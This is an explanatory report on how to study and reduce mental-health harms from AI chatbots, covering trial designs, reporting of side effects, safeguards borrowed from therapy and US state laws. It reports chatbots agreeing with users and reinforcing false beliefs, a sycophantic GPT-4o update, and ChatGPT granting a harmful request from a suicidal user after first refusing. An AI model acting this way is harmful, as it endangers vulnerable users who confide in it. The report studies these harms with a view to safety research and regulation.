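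A company could use the same method to compare several versions of a model, such as a warmer and a cooler one. In either case, the comparison shows only which version is better for users, and both could be worse than no chatbot. A two-week delay is too short to detect dependence that develops over years. If the company measures only what users type, a version that encourages people to confide will look harmful. To avoid this, the company would need to ask a random sample from each group to complete the same questionnaire outside the chat. If one in five replied, it would have to ask about 156,000 people per group to get the 31,000 it needed, and the kinds of people who replied might differ between the groups.

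Consent is a harder problem. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread between users. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts. Many users were angry that nobody had asked them, although the effect was so small that it is doubtful that anyone felt worse. An experiment on people who are confiding in a chatbot about suicide would need much stricter rules, including independent ethical review and a point at which the company must stop it.

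But a company that releases an update to everyone at once also exposes people to an unknown risk without asking them, and it has no comparison group for measuring the update's effects. Making some users wait for the update adds no new risk if the old version is safe.

### Comparison groups and health records

Researchers who cannot randomise can compare users with people of similar age, symptoms and recent life changes who do not use the chatbot. This can answer the larger question of whether AI counselling is better than none. It is also clearly better than following users without a comparison group, as Van Swearingen and colleagues did with the therapy chatbot Ash. Its main weakness is that researchers cannot match people on everything, so something they did not record, such as a recent break-up, may both make people worse and lead them to a chatbot. Researchers also need personal information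 about people who never signed up for the product.

Linking chat accounts to health records would give researchers better data on outcomes, such as hospital admissions and new prescriptions, without relying on users to fill in forms. The Danish team that searched psychiatric notes could find only patients whose clinicians had recorded their chatbot use. With linked accounts, it could also have counted patients who never mentioned a chatbot, including those who used one and stayed well.

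Health records miss anyone who gets worse without seeing a doctor, and linking them to conversations does not by itself establish cause. The people who agree to linking may also be unrepresentative. A man who believes that his neighbours are watching him is unlikely to let a company send his conversations to a hospital. For children, the law may require a parent's permission, which could exclude those who hide their reasons for using chatbots. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American pupils and found that some used chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

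A file containing both someone's medical history and their private conversations would also do great damage if it leaked. Removing names would not help much, because people mention their jobs, families and towns. Researchers could reduce the danger by linking medical records only to the dates and hours of use and the model version, and leaving the text of the conversations with the company. They could still measure the effect of a randomised delay on hospital admissions, but they could not tell which replies had done the harm.

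The best design would combine randomisation, which helps establish cause, with linked records, which provide outcomes that matter. Even then, detecting a small change in the rate of psychiatric emergencies could take millions of participants, and few companies could recruit that many with proper consent.

### Reporting side effects

Medicines regulators keep looking for side effects after a drug goes on sale, because trials are too small to reveal rare ones. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected cases, and analysts look for combinations of drug and symptom that are reported more often than expected. Analysts using the same method for chatbots might find that 4% of reports about one model mentioned delusions, compared with 1% of reports about all the others. That ratio of four would be a reason to investigate the model.

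No comparable system covers general-purpose chatbots. Psychiatric Times (2025) described its own collection of chatbot harms as necessarily anecdotal because nobody had monitored such harms systematically. Researchers have since set up voluntary reporting schemes. In SPIRALS, a Stanford University project, people who have had a harmful experience can describe it and can also donate their transcripts. Another scheme collects anonymous accounts from adults. Anonymity protects their privacy but prevents researchers from checking their medical records or finding duplicate reports.

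News stories have partly filled the gap, but they are a poor substitute. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon found 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify the outcome, 35 concerned a suicide. Only one of 61 drew on police or medical records, while 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots. These counts are of articles, so a death that five newspapers covered is counted five times. Journalists also have little reason to report milder harms, such as sleeping badly for a month or losing touch with a friend.

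A formal reporting system would collect milder cases, but it would not establish a rate or a cause. The reports would not show how many people used the model without trouble, and publicity about a lawsuit could suddenly multiply complaints about one company. Companies also change their chatbots so often that a report is of limited use without the exact version, which few users know. A person who believes that a chatbot revealed a great discovery to them will not report it as a side effect, so the system would depend heavily on relatives and clinicians.

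### Who can see the data

AI companies are able to look for harm because they hold the conversations, know which version each user had, and can randomise who gets the next update. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when disturbing conversations spread in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

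OpenAI had already worked with the MIT Media Lab on a study of 981 users, in which the heaviest users fared worst. According to MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Their doubts were reasonable, since the finding about heavy use was only a correlation. But OpenAI could have run a larger randomised trial of the break prompts at little risk.

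Outside researchers see much less. They can test models through developer interfaces, read public collections of transcripts, and ask users to donate their own. Companies publish some analyses of private conversations, such as Sharma and colleagues' work on Claude, but they choose the questions and keep the raw data. Lawsuits and state investigations may reveal more. California has coordinated a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and several US states have subpoenaed the company over users' safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). But the lawsuits concern people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative, so their records cannot provide a comparison group.

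Social media companies set a discouraging precedent. Tech Policy Press' *We need a new kind of research for the AI generation* argues that they had few incentives to share data for studies that might criticise their products, and that this has helped prolong the dispute over social media and young people's mental health. Prinstein (2025) urged the US Senate to require access for independent research, and noted that many users wrongly assume someone has reviewed these products for safety.

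Companies could give outsiders access to their models or to users' conversations. Agnew, Moore and colleagues recommend that developers give external auditors access to their models. This would allow more thorough tests with simulated users, but those tests would not show whether real users got worse. Access to conversations would let researchers look for problems the company had not thought of. Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, makes this argument about harms that nobody has yet named. It also applies to known harms, since OpenAI's three categories do not include changes in users' values. To protect privacy, outside researchers could write the analysis, have it run on the company's own computers and receive only the totals. They would still have to trust the company to supply complete data.

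The AI Psychological Research Coalition, founded by the psychologist Zak Stein, is trying to organise this work and collects the anonymous accounts from adults. Its partners include Prinstein's centre at the University of North Carolina, the Center for Humane Technology and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Fairplay (2026) announced the coalition's launch in February under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026.

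According to SmarterArticles' summary of the coalition's own release, participants agreed on seven areas for research: mental illness, thinking and learning, social relationships, emotion and identity, overreliance, people's beliefs and sources of information, and child development. The coalition also plans shared research infrastructure, a continually updated literature review, and joint work on safety testing.

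The agenda covers most of the harms known from psychotherapy, and shared infrastructure could save each team from recruiting its own few dozen users. However, the coalition describes its literature review as an effort to bridge research and advocacy, and several of its backers campaign against technology companies. These ties do not make its findings wrong, but a programme that looks mainly for harm may overlook people whom chatbots help, and companies may be slower to share data with it. The action plan includes coordination with industry, without which the coalition can collect accounts and recruit volunteers but cannot randomly assign users to receive a ChatGPT update.

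## Safeguards borrowed from clinical practice

Therapists follow rules that should prevent many of the harms described so far, such as assessing clients before treatment, warning them about risks and acting when they are in danger. Developers can build some version of nearly all these rules into a chatbot. But the evidence for several of the rules is thin even in human therapy, and few of the chatbot versions have been properly tested with real users. Some US states now require safeguards, but their strictest laws cover products offered as therapy, while most people use general-purpose chatbots.

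### Consent and screening

Before treatment begins, a therapist should explain what it involves, what the alternatives are and what could go wrong. If Ines expects a few bad nights after describing the crash, she is less likely to give up, and a client who has been told that dependence can happen may notice it sooner. The evidence that this prevents harm is suggestive. In the survey by Crawford and colleagues, people who felt they had received too little information reported lasting bad effects more often, but people harmed by therapy may also remember the explanation as worse than it was. Warnings can do some harm too, since people who expect a side effect are more likely to report one.

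*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 studies, found that mental health chatbots commonly gave detailed introductions to their role. But users can read that a chatbot is not a therapist without learning that it tends to take their side, or that a long conversation can strengthen a false belief. In November 2025 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration said that labels should also warn about overuse, give crisis information and describe how the maker showed that the product works, according to the agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

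Simply telling users they are talking to an AI probably protects them very little. In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's replies swayed even people who knew an AI had written them. A warning about a specific harm might work better, and a company could test this by showing the warning to a random half of new users.

A therapist also uses the first session to check whether therapy suits the client. This should prevent giving a weak treatment to someone who is very ill, or treating someone who would soon recover anyway. The debriefing trials are the best evidence that skipping this check can do harm.

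The FDA's committee wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing a therapy chatbot, partly to check for physical causes of their symptoms, such as drug use or a metabolic illness. It was more comfortable with chatbots for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. This preference makes sense if the main worry is that a chatbot will miss a crisis, but people with mild symptoms have the least to gain, as the school trials showed.

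A general-purpose chatbot cannot screen every user, but when a conversation turns to mental health, it could ask about sleep, unusual beliefs and suicidal thoughts, and adjust its replies to the answers. In tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, so those conditions would be the first to ask about. But someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and see no reason to mention their symptoms.

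Developers would also need to know which users their product is unsafe for. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots. Only three mentioned possible harms, and none had systematically checked how its chatbot behaved with high-risk users. The review's search ended in May 2025, so newer products may be better.

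### Time limits and planned endings

Therapy sessions usually last about 50 minutes and take place once a week. The gap gives clients practice at managing alone, but there is little evidence that long gaps are good for them. In a Dutch trial by Bruijniks and colleagues (2020), 200 people with depression had therapy either once or twice a week, with a maximum of 20 sessions in both groups. Those who went twice a week improved more. This suggests that frequent contact can help when it is part of a time-limited treatment, but it hardly supports talking to a chatbot every night.

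In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026), a panel of mental health experts recommended that developers limit how long each user can talk, or reset the chatbot's memory every day, so that harmful ideas have less chance to grow. The simulations in which replies became more concerning as conversations went on give this some support. But a daily reset would also erase any record that a user had mentioned suicide three nights in a row, which OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to preserve. A developer could keep a short safety note and discard the rest of the memory.

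Most companies and legislators have preferred reminders to limits. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires one at least every three hours when the user is a minor, and some other states require them hourly for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would have appeared rarely, if ever. Someone who talked to a chatbot all night would see the reminder but could dismiss it with a tap.

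Some services have stricter limits for teenagers. Parents can block a teenager's linked ChatGPT account during set hours, and Character.AI, a companion app, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Published trials of these limits are hard to find, so it is unclear whether they help teenagers sleep and see friends or whether teenagers just switch to another app.

Therapists also plan the end of treatment in advance to prevent dependence. The FDA's committee suggested automatic reminders that a product is for a particular condition and a fixed period. A chatbot for depression could run for eight weeks and spend the last two helping the user prepare to handle problems without it. A company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to build a chatbot that ends, and the user could switch to a general-purpose one as soon as it did.

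For a general-purpose chatbot, encouraging outside relationships during ordinary use may be more practical. When Nadia complains about Clare, the chatbot could ask when they last spoke and help her write a message. Companies could test this by randomly choosing some users to receive these prompts, then asking both groups how often they see friends. Counting messages to the chatbot would be a poor substitute, because if Nadia sent fewer, she might have switched to another chatbot.

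### Stating the values behind advice

Bergin argued on ethical grounds that therapists should state their values openly, so his case does not depend on a trial showing that disclosure reduces a therapist's influence. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents about how their models should behave, but few users will read them, and the models may not behave as the companies intend. Chen and colleagues found a preference for growth over connection in three models, and perhaps no developer chose it.

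A disclosure in the reply itself would be more useful. A chatbot that advised Paul to take the job could add that this puts his career first, and that someone who gave more weight to family duty might advise him to stay. Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that he might follow the advice anyway, but he would at least know the priority behind it. Companies could also test each new model on a fixed set of everyday dilemmas and publish which values its advice favoured.

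### Supervision and updates

In supervision, therapists discuss their cases with a more experienced colleague, who may notice that a client is stuck or that the therapist is steering the client. Bambling and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 127 people with depression to supervised or unsupervised therapists, and those with supervised therapists improved more. But a later American study of about 6,500 clients (Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) found that differences between supervisors explained less than 1% of the variation in outcomes, so the choice of supervisor may matter less than whether a therapist has one.

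Clinicians can supervise a chatbot by reading its conversations, as staff did in the Therabot trial, or by helping to write and test the rules for its replies. Only helping with the rules is practical for millions of users. The review of 21 studies found limited human oversight while people were using the chatbots. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, which appears to cover the same studies, is slightly more positive, reporting that developers often combined technical safeguards with some human oversight. Both found that few studies monitored adverse events.

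Some companies bring in a clinician only when a conversation becomes risky. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a presentation by Chase Chick, whose company, Gray Sky AI, has a licensed counsellor step in when a user mentions possible abuse or danger. A committee member asked what would stop a company from meeting a requirement for such counsellors with far too few staff. Chick replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold those professionals accountable if they cannot keep up, which would give them a strong reason to refuse a caseload they could not handle.

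Updates also need supervision, because a chatbot that was safe in a trial may behave differently a month later. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can approve a plan in which the maker lists future changes and explains how it will test each one. At the hearing, Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, said a constantly changing system is nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Two speakers from MIT proposed that makers give outside researchers a permanent way to test their models, including with simulated crises.

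General-purpose chatbots have no such approval process. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's launch and let volunteers try some versions first. People who volunteer may not resemble the users most at risk, so a small random sample of users would be a better first group. The company should also keep the old version running until it has the results. It could reverse the GPT-4o update within days only because it still had a version to restore.

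### Advice to seek help and the duty to act

Most clients who need more help are not in immediate danger. In stepped care, a service starts with the least intensive treatment likely to work and moves people to a more intensive one if they do not improve. Van Straten and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of stepped care for depression and found that it reduced symptoms by about 0.34 standard deviations more than usual care. A chatbot could be the first step if someone monitored progress and a therapist was available for the next one. Most chatbots in the review of 21 studies had underdeveloped procedures even for referring people in a crisis.

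The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, shows how far advice to seek help can fall short. She died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry and confided in it for months. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. When she told ChatGPT, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988, the US crisis line. After refusing twice, it also fulfilled a request that it should never have granted.

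Much of the list was sound advice, but Rottenberg had to carry it out alone. In a study of 1,640 suicidal patients at American veterans' hospitals, Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared usual care with a programme in which staff wrote a safety plan with the patient and then phoned to follow up. Over six months, about 3% of patients in the programme showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5% of those receiving usual care. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so the programme may not explain the whole difference. Still, this evidence is for a plan made with someone who then stays in touch. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, thinks her daughter found the chatbot's bullet points easy to ignore.

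The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, would first have asked when the suicidal thoughts had started that day and what had happened just before. A therapist would use the answers to judge the danger and agree a plan with the client. If the danger were immediate, the therapist could break confidentiality to contact relatives or emergency services. Many US states also require therapists to protect people whom a client threatens, a duty that goes back to a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents*. A therapist who ignores clear danger can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. AI companies do not hold such licences, and courts hearing lawsuits by bereaved families may decide whether the companies owe their users a similar duty.

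A duty to act might not have saved Rottenberg. Her human therapist had that duty but did not know she was in danger, while OpenAI's servers held months of her messages about it. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have revealed more to the people around her. That is plausible, but many people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Therapists can learn more of what clients withhold by asking what they discuss with AI. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 35% of more than 1,200 American psychologists surveyed had patients who used AI as an additional therapist.

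In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, a feature that lets ChatGPT users name someone in advance, who must agree to the role. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, the user sees a notice that OpenAI may notify the contact, with suggestions for starting a conversation with that person. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but none of the user's words.

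OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She cautioned that a user can avoid it by opening another account, and that a friend who declines the role could add to the user's distress. The feature also depends on the user wanting somebody to know, and Rottenberg, who hid her thoughts from everyone close to her, might never have switched it on.

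The companies' own tests, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, suggest that models now respond better to suicidal users, though mainly in short exchanges. None of these tests measured whether a user got help. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations, it did so 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Both models are now out of date, but the gap between single messages and long conversations matters for someone like Rottenberg, whose exchanges with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

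Requiring companies to report every user who seems to be in danger would produce mostly false alerts, and it could backfire in other ways too. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) estimated that state laws requiring therapists to warn about violent patients increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided risky patients. This is weak evidence because homicide rates change for many reasons, but it is a reason to try less drastic measures first.

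Wilcox would like a trained person to join the conversation and offer help. In Psychiatric Times (2025), Whiteside makes a similar proposal and also wants AI companies to help pay for crisis services that could take such handovers. Those services would need the money to handle the extra contacts. The 988 line receives about 150,000 contacts a week. If a fifth of the 1.35 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning each week are American, handing them all over would add 270,000.

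### What the rules require

The United States has no federal law on AI therapy, so states have written their own. The table shows four of these laws and the FDA committee's nonbinding advice.

| Rule | What it covers | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Anything offered as therapy | A licensed professional must conduct it; clients must consent in writing before a clinician uses AI on recorded sessions |
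| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' health information |
| California SB 243, in force 2026 | Companion chatbots | Published crisis protocol; break reminders for minors; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119, signed 2026 | Companion chatbots used by minors | Independent child safety audits; a right to sue for actual harm |
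| FDA committee, 2025 | Devices meant to treat mental illness | Assessment by a clinician, a crisis plan, one-tap access to help, screen-time limits, monitoring after release |

Illinois also forbids therapists to let AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a summary published by an app maker. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois, but these laws differ more than its title suggests. Tennessee's is a single sentence that forbids presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional, so a company can still offer therapeutic conversations with an AI if it doesn't make that claim.

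California nearly joined the stricter group. Its legislature passed SB 903 with one vote against it. Senator Padilla's office had described the bill as a ban on offering therapy through companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He objected that its restrictions were too broad, for example in requiring direct approval of routine screening results (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). He signed a narrower law, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians and extends medical confidentiality to health care chatbots.

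California's SB 243 will produce the first official figures on crisis referrals, but they will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's own counts. Companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will not show how many people called a crisis line or what happened to them. A follow-up survey of a random sample of users who received referrals would be more informative.

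The FDA has moved slowly. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Any resulting rules would probably not cover ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because the FDA regulates products intended to diagnose or treat illness, and these are general-purpose chatbots.

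None of the state laws in the table requires a planned ending, disclosure of a model's values or staged updates. Lawmakers have mostly chosen safeguards that an inspector can check by reading a screen, such as a notice or a crisis number.

### Could safeguards drive people away?

Someone who has finally told a chatbot about their despair may feel rejected if it responds with a crisis number, and close the app. They may then try a chatbot with weaker safeguards or tell nobody else. The FDA's committee centred its discussion on a similar hypothetical patient, a depressed person who had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try a chatbot. A rule that only humans may give therapy could leave that patient untreated.

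Whether a firm referral is worth this risk depends on how many people it moves to better care and how many it drives away. Suppose that care like the veterans' hospital programme lowers the risk of suicidal behaviour by 40%, and that talking to a chatbot lowers it by 5%. Compared with letting everyone keep chatting, the referral prevents more harm if

people moved to care × (40 − 5) > people who leave with nothing × 5

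One person who moves to such care then makes up for seven who leave, so if only one user in 100 gets that care, the net benefit is gone once seven in 100 leave. The 5% is a guess, and if a chatbot is increasing the danger, the user is better off leaving. A company could make referrals less harmful by having the chatbot stay in the conversation, ask what makes calling difficult and help the user prepare for the call.

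The laws also don't cover much of the use they were meant to make safer. A company that never offers ChatGPT as therapy is probably not breaking Illinois's law when a user tells it to play a therapist, as Rottenberg did. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded the therapy chatbot Ash got a message urging them to complain to their legislators about the ban. They could still use ChatGPT. Losing Ash may matter less than its makers believe, because Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference in depression between users of a different therapy chatbot and users of ordinary ChatGPT. But the ban removes products a regulator could inspect and leaves the ones that most people use.

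Laws on companion chatbots may cover more of this use because they apply based on what a product does. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes two that take effect in January 2027. Washington's covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, which could include a general-purpose chatbot with a memory. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that the definition may also cover a shop's customer service bot if it is friendly enough. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the stricter duties only to chatbots with many users who regularly ask for emotional support, a number companies can estimate from their own data.

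Researchers can test the objection because the state bans took effect at different times. If bans drive people to worse products or to nothing, surveys should find that after August 2025 more people in Illinois than in neighbouring states switched to general-purpose chatbots or went without help. Emergency visits for self-harm would be a more important measure, but therapy apps probably have too few users in any one state for a ban to change that number noticeably.
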